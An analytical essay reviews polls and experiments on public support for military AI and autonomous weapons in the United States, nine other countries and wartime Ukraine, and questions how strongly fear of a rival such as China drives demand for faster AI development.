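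This study and the American experiments tested different things, so their results don't show that threat matters in one and not in the other. Rosendorf and colleagues compared one dangerous enemy with another, and had no version in which the country faced no danger. They also asked about using a weapon the country already had, whereas a rival's weapons programme bears on whether to build one. Their result counts against the idea that people approve of autonomous weapons because they picture a particular kind of enemy, but it gives little evidence about whether people want to match what a rival is building.

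### Six military uses in nine countries

Fully autonomous killing is only one of the things an army might do with AI, and people like it least. In the nine-country survey by Jungherr and colleagues, the average ratings in three of the countries, from 1 for "not at all appropriate" to 7 for "completely appropriate", were as follows:

| Use of AI | Britain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
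| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.50 |
| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 5.52 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 5.40 |
| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.98 |

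Respondents in all nine countries rated the last use lowest. Its ratings included 4.15 in Germany, 4.22 in Finland, 4.42 in France, 4.65 in Italy, 4.87 in Spain and 5.06 in Taiwan. These ratings may be somewhat high because the question described a "defence system" that destroyed "enemy units", which some people may have pictured shooting down missiles. Jungherr and colleagues think principled objections would probably have been more strongly linked to people's answers if the question had described an attacking weapon.

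They conclude that people in general accept military AI, with average support in every country above the midpoint of the scale, which they give as 3.5. The midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4, and they seem to use that figure later, when they say that only Britain's 3.89 for autonomous killing fell below the midpoint. The error makes no difference for the other five uses, where the lowest average in any country was Britain's 4.45 for suggesting attack options. For autonomous killing, Germany's 4.15 and Britain's 3.89 would both count as acceptance if the midpoint were 3.5, but Germany's average is only 0.15 above the correct midpoint and Britain's is 0.11 below it. Both publics are fairly described as split, and the British average can't be distinguished from neutral after allowing for sampling error.

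The averages also leave out everyone who gave no rating. The share who answered "cannot assess" for all six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People who objected to machine killing on principle were more likely than others to rate none of the uses, so the averages are probably a little more favourable to autonomous weapons than public opinion is.

Americans averaged 6.05 out of 7 in agreement that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. They then gave an average of 4.31 to a system that destroys enemy units with no human involved. The wording may explain some of this gap, but many people seem not to have connected the general principle with the specific weapon. The gap also suggests that a government could get a cautious or a permissive answer from the same public by choosing which of the two to ask about.

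Jungherr and colleagues averaged each person's six ratings and compared people who differed in one attitude but were alike in the others measured. Seeing AI as good for society was most strongly associated with support, which rose by 0.45 points for each extra point of perceived benefit. Someone who rated AI's benefits at 6 would typically rate the military uses about 1.4 points higher than someone who rated the benefits at 3. That difference is larger than the 0.9-point gap between Americans' support for satellite analysis and for autonomous killing.

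Hawkishness had a weaker link to support. The researchers measured it with questions such as whether war is sometimes necessary to protect a country's interests and whether the country needs a strong military. Each extra point of hawkishness was associated with 0.17 points more support, so the same three-point difference between two people would correspond to about half a point. The unexpected link between seeing AI as risky and supporting its military use was weaker still, at 0.10 per point, or 0.3 points for a three-point difference.

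Other results in the survey offer little evidence that the security dilemma explains this link. The researchers had expected people with less faith in international rules and institutions to support military AI more, on the reasoning that a lawless world calls for better weapons. Those people supported it less, and the effect was as large as the one for risk. Trust in China had no clear relationship with support in any country, including Taiwan, which China claims and threatens to take by force. Distrust of Russia went with slightly more support in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain. Going from complete trust in Russia to none would add about 0.3 of a point.

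Geography doesn't explain much of the difference between countries either. Taiwan was the most favourable to autonomous weapons, as one might expect, but Spain, which is far from any likely invader, came third, and Finland, which has a 1,300-kilometre border with Russia, was near the bottom. People in every country seem to have judged military AI mainly by their opinion of AI in general. The survey suggests that an American who finds chatbots useful is more likely to support military AI than one who worries a lot about China, but it cannot show that good experiences with chatbots cause that support.

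### What is left of the threat explanation

The evidence best supports a narrow version of the threat explanation, in which more Americans think the United States should build autonomous weapons when they learn that another country is building them. Horowitz found this in an experiment, as did DiGiuseppe and his co-authors, and responses to Gallup's conditional question are consistent with it. The claim is fairly reliable, at least for Americans who accept the news as fact and answer soon after reading it.

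Broader versions of the claim have weaker evidence behind them. A general sense of danger does not seem to be enough, because most Americans expected AI attacks from abroad and still did not favour the weapons until Gallup mentioned that others might have them first. There is also little sign that people are keener on military AI where the likely enemy is closer or less trusted. The only experiment to test whether a threatened public loses interest in arms control did not support that idea.

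None of these researchers asked whether the government should move faster, so people who said yes to a weapon were only permitting it, and may be content for the work to take 20 years. In Gallup's study, 53% would support developing autonomous weapons if other nations did so first, but when asked about the trade-off between speed and safety, only 9% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible at the expense of safety rules. At least 44% of Americans must therefore have accepted the weapons under that condition without wanting AI in general developed at full speed.

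There is also little sign that supporters care enough to campaign for autonomous weapons. Horowitz noted that the weapons were not a hot-button issue for Americans and that many answers might be non-attitudes, opinions people form on the spot because someone has asked. By early 2021 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had 172 member organisations in 65 countries, and nobody had built a comparable popular movement to get the weapons sooner. In March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, ARI's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026) still reported majorities for restrictions.

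Demand for speed would not be hard to test. Researchers could tell everyone when the government plans to have an autonomous weapon ready, tell a randomly chosen group that a rival will have one two years earlier, and ask whether the government should keep to its schedule, slow down, or hurry with less testing. A third group could hear about the rival along with the case against hurrying, which would address Carpenter's objection. If people who learned of the rival's date mostly chose to keep to the schedule, the race argument would have persuaded them to accept the weapon but not to demand it sooner.

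## Americans and the argument that China must be beaten, 2018–2025

In the weapons experiments, people read that another country was building a weapon and said whether theirs should build it too. The race argument is more demanding, because it holds that the United States must put more into AI, and sooner, to stay ahead of China. *Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) tested this argument on 2,000 American adults, whom the polling company YouGov surveyed between 6 and 14 June 2018. Both researchers were affiliated with the Center for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford. The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund and Good Ventures, a foundation that also pays for work on the dangers of AI, funded them.

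### The race argument in an experiment

Every respondent first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China investing billions of dollars in AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. A control group read nothing more. The others each read one of three additional texts, which the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B* prints in full:

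- **Nationalist:** Some military and technology leaders want the government to invest much more so that American AI stays ahead of China's. A leaked memo by a national security official compares China's effort to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and warns that China may get there first.
- **War risks:** The two countries may race to deploy military systems that they do not understand or cannot control. Elon Musk warns of a third world war.
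- **Common humanity:** The same warning about military systems, but with the physicist Stephen Hawking in place of Musk. Hawking fears that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation, but thinks that people can use it for good if they manage it properly.

Respondents then rated two statements, in random order. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that the country should try hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

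| Text | Invest more: agree | Invest more: disagree | Cooperate: agree | Cooperate: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risks | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The nationalist text did not make people keener on military AI. Agreement was slightly lower than in the control group. With about 500 people in each group, a difference of up to six points could be due to chance, so Zhang and Dafoe could have missed a small increase, but probably not one of more than about five points.

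The control group had also read that China was racing, and the statement about investment mentioned falling behind China, so everyone had seen the main part of the race argument before answering. The experiment shows only that a leaked memo and a call to action add little for people who have just read about an arms race. It can't show how they would have answered if nobody had mentioned China.

Only the war-risks text had a detectable effect, and it reduced support for investment. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* puts the reduction at 27%. This is probably the relative drop in the average score, which fell from about 0.6 to about 0.4 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). It can't mean percentage points, because agreement fell by only three. Even this effect is doubtful, because the researchers made six comparisons, testing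 three texts against the control group on two statements. If none of the texts had worked, there would still have been roughly a one in four chance that at least one comparison looked significant. The common-humanity text contained the same warning about uncontrollable weapons and had no such effect.

Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone who wants to warn the public about an arms race has to explain the trade-offs between policies, mainly because people who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, where −1 would mean that people treated the policies as strict alternatives and 0 that the answers were unrelated. In the group that read about the risks of war, it was −0.12, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*. The researchers took this as a sign that these readers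 had begun to see a conflict between the policies, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

In their advice, the researchers assume that military investment makes cooperation less likely. Many respondents may have understood that claim and disagreed with it, as Americans did in the 1980s when they wanted both new missiles and a treaty. But the researchers were right that answers to a question about one policy are weak evidence of what people would give up for it.

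### The same choice in different words

Later pollsters did make people choose between speed and caution, though they described the choice in very different ways.

Gallup's 2025 question did not mention a rival, and 80% chose to keep rules for safety and data security while 9% chose speed. Gallup asked it in the same survey as its questions about autonomous weapons, in partnership with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that wants the United States to out-compete China in technology. The nonprofit therefore had no obvious reason to want a question that made speed look unpopular. Vigers and Lall report that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans chose rules.

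For a Fox News (2025) poll that named China, a Democratic and a Republican polling firm interviewed 1,001 registered voters between 12 and 15 December 2025. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about eight in ten favoured a careful approach, to manage potential risks to the country, and two in ten preferred rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China. Fox has a largely conservative audience but was not campaigning for either answer.

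These figures are very close to those from a 2025 Axios Harris poll in which the choice, as reported, did not mention a rival. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* reports that 77% said companies should get AI right even if progress was slower, and 23% favoured rapid advances. If naming China had a large effect, the Fox poll would probably show more support for speed than the Harris poll. But the Harris question was about businesses and the Fox question was about the country, so the two polls are only loosely comparable.

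In late June 2024, AIPI, a think tank that campaigns for a more cautious path in AI, asked 1,040 Americans about China. TIME reports that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving "as fast as possible to be the first country to get extremely powerful AI". The wording favored AIPI's position. The question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone who feared China could choose caution for that reason. "Extremely powerful AI" may also sound more like a threat than a prize.

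In another AIPI question, 23% wanted the United States to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage. Half preferred that the United States use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and tests that would stop any country from building such a system. The second option offered both American power and safety, but the question did not address whether the United States could actually stop China.

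The main exception comes from the consultancy Public First. In *What does the public think about AI?*, Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) found in May 2024 that 43% of Americans wanted their country to stay at the frontier of AI, while 35% preferred responsible development even if China took the lead. The question mentioned a drawback of caution but none of staying at the frontier, the opposite of a question that mentions only the dangers of speed.

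For the remaining poll, *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024), America's New Majority Project asked the same question twice, once before and once after questions about China. Some pollsters let people say they were unsure and others apparently didn't, so the last column of the table excludes everyone who did not choose a side.

| Survey | The option for speed | Speed | Caution | Speed, among those who chose |
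|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | As quickly as possible, with fewer safety rules | 9% | 80% | 10% |
| Fox News, 2025 | Rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| America's New Majority Project, 2024 | As quickly as possible | 19% | 66% | 22% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Rapid advances by companies | 23% | 77% | 23% |
| AIPI, 2024 | As fast as possible, to outpace China | 23% | 50% | 32% |
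| America's New Majority Project, after questions about China | As quickly as possible | 33% | 50% | 40% |
| Public First, 2024 | Stay at the frontier | 43% | 35% | 55% |

Support for speed ranges from 10% to 55% among respondents who chose an option. All these surveys took place within 20 months, and opinion could hardly have changed enough in that time to explain the range. Most of the difference probably comes from how the options were worded. "Fewer rules for safety and data security" sounds like a loss to anyone who has a bank account to protect, while few people would object to "staying at the frontier", which many may have understood as being in the lead rather than moving faster.

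Not every poll that mentions a drawback of caution produces a result like Public First's. When Change Research asked 2,299 registered voters in March 2025 about stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive globally, a majority still wanted the rules. Its respondents could picture rules as something a government does, whereas "responsible development" is vaguer and may have seemed a weak reason to let China win.

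People answer differently when a question offers no alternative. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed voters an unattributed statement by David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, that the country must do everything it can to help its companies win, including removing red tape. Of these voters, 35% agreed, 21% disagreed and 44% did neither. A larger share, 60%, agreed with an unattributed quotation from Pope Leo XIV asking the builders of AI to cultivate moral discernment, though someone could easily agree with both statements. The study's sponsor, the Institute for Family Studies, opposes federal limits on state AI laws, while Sacks supported them.

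### Asking again after mentioning China

America's New Majority Project came closest to measuring how the argument that China must be beaten changes demand for faster AI deployment. The project is associated with Newt Gingrich, a former Republican Speaker of the House. With his company, Gingrich360, and the polling firm McLaughlin & Associates, it surveyed 2,000 registered voters online from 11 to 14 May 2024.

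Voters first said whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI "as quickly as possible or that put limits on its development". They then read that a slowdown in American AI could let China and its Communist Party take the lead. Asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety, 43% chose China taking the lead and 36% chose rapid American development. In another question, 74% said they did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an international agreement to limit AI. When voters answered the original question again, support for speed had risen from 19% to 33%, and support for limits had fallen from 66% to 50%.

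Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of this 14-point rise came from thinking about China and how much came from hearing the same question twice. A comparison group asked about another topic, such as AI in hospitals, before hearing the question again would have shown how many people change their answers without being asked about China.

Differences between age groups suggest that China did matter:

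| Generation | China the greater risk | Speed, first answer | Speed, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby boomers and older | 49% | 14% | 30% |
| Generation X | 44% | 16% | 36% |
| Millennials | 41% | 25% | 33% |
| Generation Z | 23% | 34% | 35% |

The youngest voters were by far the least worried about China, and their support for speed barely moved. If repetition alone had caused the rise, their support would probably have risen too. But more of them supported speed to begin with, so fewer may have been open to persuasion.

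The 14 points are still probably close to the most that the argument can achieve in one sitting. Voters were told as fact that slowing down could give China the lead. Opponents of the race argument dispute this, but voters heard nothing from them. The option to develop AI quickly also had no stated drawbacks. America's New Majority Project acknowledges in its own summary that rapid development remained "a minority position". At least 10% of voters thought China leading in AI was the greater danger but still did not choose rapid development.

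### Wanting to lead without wanting fewer rules

In 2025 the research organisation RAND asked a national sample of 2,000 Americans how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing and using AI. On a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), 72% answered 6 or more and 37% answered 10. Concern about China becoming the leader was almost identical, with 72% at 6 or more and 38% at 10. RAND funded the survey from its own income and donations.

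RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports "a resounding yes" on whether the public shares the White House's view that AI is a competition the country must win. It compares the survey with the administration's AI Action Plan, released that July, and describes public opinion as in sync, at least for now, with a policy that aims for global dominance in AI.

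The public does seem to share the broad goal, but the survey, as reported, did not cover how fast to develop AI or how to regulate it, which were the controversial parts of the plan. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the plan opposed government regulation on the grounds that it would impede American dominance. In the Gallup survey, taken the same spring as RAND's, 79% of Americans wanted the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries and 80% wanted rules that might slow it down, so at least 59% wanted both. Gallup also found that only 14% wanted the United States to develop AI independently, while 42% preferred to work in a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, a goal that "dominance" describes poorly.

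RAND's scale also cannot show that winning should be "a top national priority", as its report suggests, because a respondent can give a 10 to AI leadership and to cheaper groceries, safer streets and better schools. To measure priority, a pollster has to make respondents choose between issues.

A person who wants the United States to lead in AI needs further beliefs to conclude that it should have fewer rules. Suppose the United States is a year ahead of China and a safety test delays each new model by two months. If the delays do not accumulate, the country is still ten months ahead, so someone who cares a great deal about leading can support the test. She would have reason to oppose it if she thought the lead was only a month, that delays would accumulate, or that companies would move abroad. Even then, she might accept losing the lead if she thought an untested model was more dangerous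 than a Chinese one.

A country can also try to stay ahead by slowing its rival. For the *National Tracking Poll* (2025) of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, Morning Consult surveyed 2,076 registered voters. The survey took place in February 2025, a few weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with a powerful and cheap model. Seventy-four percent were very or somewhat concerned that China's progress could threaten national security, and 73% agreed that the United States should restrict sales of chips to China. ARI told respondents that China relied on American-designed chips, so the wording favoured restrictions, but Change Research also found a majority for slowing China's AI development. Fear of China can thus lead voters to support slowing China without demanding faster AI at home.

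RAND's other main finding further weakens the evidence for a link between fear of China and support for faster AI deployment. People who called themselves more familiar with AI applications put more value on American leadership, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age. But they were not reliably more or less worried about China leading. RAND infers that many Americans care about leadership more because they see an opportunity than because they are afraid. That is plausible, but people who like technology may both use more of it and want their country to excel at it.

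In Gallup's survey, 56% of those who preferred speed trusted AI at least somewhat to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 30% of those who preferred rules. As with military AI in the nine-country survey, people's views of the technology seem to predict their answers better than their fear of a rival does.

Cues from leaders may also explain why the goal is so much more popular than the means. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes politicians of both parties at a Senate hearing that May. The Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". At the same hearing Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". If people take cues from leaders, they should adopt their shared aim and divide over the rules on which leaders disagree. Americans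 have adopted the aim but have divided less over rules than the theory predicts.

Americans' support for faster AI development may partly follow party cues. In May 2024, when Joe Biden was president, 24% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans in the New Majority survey initially chose the fastest possible development. By December 2025, after Trump had made AI dominance his policy, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support forging ahead, Balara reports. The questions differed and the 2024 gap was small, so this is only weak evidence that voters were following their president.

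### How large the effect is and whether it lasts

Zhang and Dafoe found that the race argument had roughly no effect on Americans when added to news of an arms race. The New Majority pollsters found a 14-point shift in favour of speed after raising the possibility that China could take the lead, but they had no control group. Vigers and Lall found that support for building autonomous weapons also rose by 14 points if other nations built them first, but their question did not mention speed. These results suggest that the argument can sway a minority of voters during a survey, and that half or more still prefer limits after hearing it.

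None of these researchers surveyed the same people again to see whether the change lasted. Zhang and Dafoe measured responses immediately after people read the texts, and the New Majority pollsters measured them within a single questionnaire. A lasting effect is possible. Zhang and Dafoe suggested that future researchers try newspaper opinion articles, which Alexander Coppock and colleagues found in 2018 could shift readers' views for weeks. But those readers saw a full argument, and few also saw a rebuttal from an opposing politician.

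A survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gives some idea of how convincing people find the argument when they also hear the other side. Between 30 July and 7 August 2025, it gave 1,202 adults a briefing and arguments for and against several proposals. Experts from each side had reviewed this material. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulating AI that makes important decisions convincing, including the claim that too much caution would hurt innovation, while between 77% and 84% found the arguments for regulation convincing. In the end, 79% wanted such programs to pass a government test before anyone could use them.

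In March 2024 the figure had been 81%, so support had hardly changed in a period that included DeepSeek's breakthrough and the White House's plan. If hearing about the race permanently turned many people against rules, support should have fallen more by then. However, the surveys sampled different people, so individual changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Support for a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons fell further, from 81% to 74%, and the case against that treaty included the warning that enemies could gain the upper hand. The drop may be a small lasting effect of the race argument, but the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, which were in the news throughout those 17 months, could also explain it.

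## Ukraine at war, 2022–2026

Ukrainians face a real threat, whereas American pollsters have to ask people to suppose that a rival is getting ahead. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, began a full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022, and has bombed Ukrainian cities ever since. Ukrainians have also watched cheap drones, many of them built in Ukraine, hold off a much larger army. If danger or visible success in war makes a public demand weapons sooner, it should do so in Ukraine. But Ukrainians have experienced both at once for more than four years, so their effects are hard to separate.

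### Drones that people paid for

In June 2022, the television presenter Serhiy Prytula asked Ukrainians to help buy the army three Bayraktar TB2s, large Turkish drones. Videos of TB2s destroying Russian vehicles had spread widely in the first weeks of the invasion. His foundation collected about 600 million hryvnias, roughly $20 million, in three days. The manufacturer then donated three drones to Ukraine, and the foundation spent most of the money on access to satellite images.

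These donors paid to get weapons to the army sooner than the state would have bought them. Their donations clearly show demand for speed, and are better evidence of it than poll answers. Other fundraisers concentrated on small first-person-view drones, which cost a few hundred dollars and which a pilot flies into a target using the view from the drone's camera. In July 2022 the government began its own programme, the Army of Drones, and took donations for it. In the autumn of 2023, crowds protested week after week in Kyiv and other cities, demanding that councils spend money on the armed forces before repaving streets.

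In 2023 the state also lifted import duties and value-added tax on drones and many of their parts, and allowed manufacturers a profit of up to 25% on government contracts. That December, President Volodymyr Zelensky promised that Ukraine would make a million drones in 2024. The defence ministry later said it had bought more than 1.5 million that year and planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025. Public pressure may have made the government act faster, but soldiers were also asking for drones and the army was short of artillery shells, so ministers had good reasons to buy drones whatever civilians wanted.

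The donations also don't show what share of Ukrainians wanted more drones, since some of the money came from companies and from abroad. A survey gives a better idea of how widely people shared the donors' priorities. In February 2025, 60% of Ukrainians told the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) that the public's main task was to support the armed forces and fight Russian aggression (Khamitsevych, *Poll*), a priority few people in a country at peace would share.

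Much of what civilians know about drones comes from videos that military units publish. The government has encouraged filming by giving units points for hits proven on video, and units can exchange these points for more drones. They have less reason to publish their misses. Kirichenko (2025) puts the accuracy of first-person-view drones without AI at 30–50%, so at least half of these attacks failed, though someone who watched only the videos might think nearly all of them succeeded. Drones were still effective, and by October 2025 they were causing 70–80% of battlefield casualties.

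### AI guidance and ground robots

AI mostly helps with the last part of a drone's flight. The pilot chooses a target, and software keeps the drone pointed at it, even if Russian jamming cuts the radio link. According to Kirichenko, this raised accuracy to around 80%. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* calls this stage partial autonomy, in which people still oversee the decision to attack. Because a person has picked the target, such a drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense Carpenter and Horowitz asked Americans about.

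By the spring of 2026, wheeled and tracked robots were routinely carrying supplies and fighting, and developers were testing software that lets drones attack in coordinated swarms. Small Wars Journal's *Ukraine Bets on AI* (2026) counts more than 2,000 Ukrainian arms manufacturers and military technology firms. In November, AFP's *'A moral red line'?* (2026) described the world as close to a revolution in autonomous weapons, two days before governments met in Geneva to discuss limits on them.

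A civilian watching a drone hit a tank usually can't tell whether a pilot or a program steered the drone for the last few hundred metres. So Ukrainians who wanted more drones because of what they had seen were not necessarily asking for more AI.

### What pollsters have not asked

No published poll seems to have asked Ukrainians about autonomous weapons or military AI. Neither Jungherr and colleagues' nine-country survey nor Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) included Ukraine. The common claim that Ukrainians want such weapons quickly therefore rests on what they have done, such as donating and building drones, and on what their officials say. Danylo Tsvok, a senior official responsible for AI, told the Associated Press that AI was "not only a competitive advantage. It's about our survival." Many Ukrainians may agree with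 him, but he was describing the country's needs rather than public demand, as Trump was when he spoke about the race with China.

In January 2026, KIIS interviewed 1,003 adults by telephone. It asked about their use of AI and about strikes on Russia, but not about using AI to carry out the strikes. Kravchenko (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 27% used AI at least weekly, up from 17% a year earlier. Another 41% knew of AI but had never tried it, and 10% had not heard of it. Weekly use ranged from 58% of people under 30 to 9% of those aged 60 and over.

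*Ukrainians believe Ukraine should hit facilities in Russia* (Balachuk, 2026) reports that 90% in the same survey said Ukraine should strike Russian territory. At least 63% of respondents therefore supported the strikes but did not use AI every week, so support for attacking Russia does not depend on familiarity with the technology. The nine-country survey suggests that support for AI weapons might depend on familiarity, but nobody knows whether that pattern holds in a country under attack.

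A poll on AI weapons would have to reach the Ukrainians who don't use AI. Gradus' *85% of Ukrainians use AI, but only 6% pay for it* gives a far higher figure for March 2026 than KIIS found two months earlier, when 37% used AI at least occasionally. Use can't have more than doubled in that time. Gradus surveys people through a smartphone app, so it probably missed many of the older and less connected people KIIS reached by telephone. A survey of military AI that used the same method would probably overstate public enthusiasm.

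### Resisting at any cost

Researchers know much more about how far Ukrainians will go to defend their country. For *At any cost* (2024), Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon ran an experiment with 1,160 Ukrainians in July 2022 to find out whether people weigh the costs of self-defence or resist regardless. They asked respondents to choose between pairs of strategies that Zelensky might follow over the next three months. Each strategy had five features:

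- **Territory:** Ukraine cedes nothing, cedes Crimea, or cedes Crimea and the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk.
- **Political outcome:** Ukraine keeps full independence, becomes neutral and gives up on joining NATO and the European Union, or gets a government controlled by Russia.
- **Civilian deaths:** about 6,000, 12,000 or 24,000.
- **Military deaths:** the same three numbers.
- **Risk of a Russian nuclear strike:** none, 5% or 15%.

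The researchers set each feature at random to measure how much it changed people's choices. People were 36 percentage points less likely to choose a strategy with a Russian-controlled government than one with full independence. Ceding all three territories lowered the chance by 20 points. When respondents could avoid a Russian-controlled government, 79% did so regardless of the lives lost or the nuclear risk.

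Dill and her colleagues found that respondents first looked for the strategy that kept the country independent and whole, and paid much attention to deaths only when the two strategies offered the same outcome. They found no sign that respondents would accept more deaths for a good outcome than for a bad one, as people who weigh costs against benefits should.

*Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (2026) describes how the researchers repeated the experiment with 2,580 people between December 2024 and January 2025 to test whether the original losses and risks had been too low to change anyone's mind. Half of the respondents saw the original numbers. The other half considered a whole year of fighting, with up to 160,000 military deaths and a nuclear risk of up to 45%. The share who rejected a Russian-controlled government was 76% in the first group and 77% in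 the second.

It would be easy to conclude that people who will resist at any cost must also want every weapon as soon as possible. Answers about nuclear weapons suggest otherwise. Ukraine gave up the nuclear arsenal it had inherited from the Soviet Union in return for security assurances, including from Russia, in 1994. In December 2024, KIIS asked 2,000 people whether Ukraine should restore its nuclear weapons, and randomly gave them one of three versions of the question. Euromaidan Press' *Majority of Ukrainians support nuclear weapons restoration, new poll shows* gives the results:

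| Version of the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No further information | 73% | 20% |
| The West would impose sanctions and end its support | 46% | 44% |
| The West would impose sanctions, but Ukraine could hold out until the weapons were ready | 58% | 33% |

Support fell by 27 points when the question mentioned a drawback, and it recovered by 12 points when respondents heard that Ukraine could survive the wait. Some apparently worried that the country would lose its Western weapons before it had nuclear ones. Ukrainians refused to trade away their independence, but they did consider the drawbacks of a particular way of protecting it. They might treat AI weapons the same way, supporting them in general but hesitating if, for example, rushing them into use led to more deaths among their own soldiers.

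The 73% support also looks more like acceptance of nuclear weapons than demand for them. In a November 2024 poll by the New Europe Center, 31.3% of respondents chose developing nuclear weapons as the best guarantee of Ukraine's security, according to Euromaidan Press' *Nuclear weapons better than NATO, Ukrainians now think* (2024). The government said it had no plans to build any, as Kyiv Independent's *73 percent of Ukrainians favor restoring nuclear arms arsenal, poll shows* reports, and continued to ask for NATO membership. It could apparently decline to build nuclear weapons even though nearly three-quarters of the public supported having them.

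### Danger or success

If success at the front made Ukrainians more determined, their determination should have fallen when the war went badly. The army retook large areas in the autumn of 2022, but its counteroffensive in the summer of 2023 failed, and Russia then slowly gained ground. In 2025 the United States stopped giving direct military and financial aid. By mid-2026 Ukraine was regaining more territory than it was losing for the first time since 2023, according to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region. Several surveys cover these changes:

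| What pollsters measured | Earlier | Later | Ukraine's fortunes in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a Russian-controlled government | 79%, July 2022 | 76–77%, winter 2024–25 | Worse |
| Put keeping all territory next | 72%, July 2022 | 65%, winter 2024–25 | Worse |
| Support strikes on Russia | 90%, February 2023 | 90%, January 2026 | Worse |
| Support strikes on more than military targets | 52%, February 2023 | 80%, January 2026 | Worse |
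| Will endure the war "as long as it takes" (KIIS) | 57%, December 2024 | Almost two-thirds, January 2026 | Worse |
| Will endure hardship as long as it takes (Institute of Sociology) | 50%, July 2024 | 58%, April 2026 | Worse, then better |

Only the answers on territory clearly changed with the fighting. The KIIS figures on endurance fit worst with the idea that success drives determination. Ukrinform's *Resilience rate* reports that the share willing to endure as long as necessary had fallen to 57% by December 2024. The share then rose through 2025, while Ukraine was losing ground and American support, and was higher still in January 2026, when Russian strikes had left people without heat or power in severe cold. *A grim reality and a brighter future*, an analysis by the Warsaw think tank OSW, suggests that Russian and American pressure to make concessions may have united Ukrainians.

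Ukrainians also came to support strikes on a wider range of targets in Russia. The share who wanted to strike only military targets fell from 38% to 10%. By January 2026, 48% also wanted to hit oil, gas and the energy sector, and 25% thought Ukraine should strike the Russian population, up from 13%. This looks like retaliation, because Russia was destroying Ukrainian power stations at the time. But Ukrainian drones had begun to reach refineries deep inside Russia, so some people may have supported these strikes because they could see them working.

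Comparing individuals gives a different result. In April 2026, the Institute of Sociology of Ukraine's academy of sciences surveyed 1,033 people, about 93% of whom had suffered some personal loss in the war. PONARS Eurasia reports that people with severe losses were no more or less willing to endure hardship than others, but people who were optimistic about the war were more willing. Taken alone, this suggests that the prospect of success affects willingness to endure hardship more than suffering does.

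Other researchers have also found that suffering does not always make people less willing to compromise. In both of Dill and her colleagues' surveys, the people most affected by the war were less opposed to concessions. *Red lines versus negotiables* (Getmansky, Grushetsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that in July 2022, people who had come under gunfire or had to shelter from bombs were, if anything, more open to some concessions. By May 2023, support for a settlement had dropped, especially among those who had lost friends or relatives. People who were optimistic about the war were also less supportive of a settlement.

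But people who have lost a relative at the front face the same danger of Russian occupation as neighbours who have lost no one. If fear of occupation makes nearly everyone determined, comparing people with heavy and light losses will not detect that effect. It is also unclear whether optimism causes determination. OSW cites sociologists who think that people under long and extreme stress come to believe in good outcomes because this helps them carry on, in which case the determination may come first.

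Identity could also explain part of the link. PONARS Eurasia found that 62% of those who saw themselves first as citizens of Ukraine would endure hardship indefinitely, compared with 44% of everyone else. People strongly attached to the country may be both more hopeful about the war and more willing to endure it. This is some of the better evidence for the national pride explanation, although feeling like a citizen is not quite the same as feeling proud.

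The part of the rise in endurance that coincides with better news from the front is the least certain. The Institute of Sociology's respondents filled in an online questionnaire in 2024 but spoke to an interviewer in 2026, and some people may be more willing to say they will hold out forever when another person is listening.

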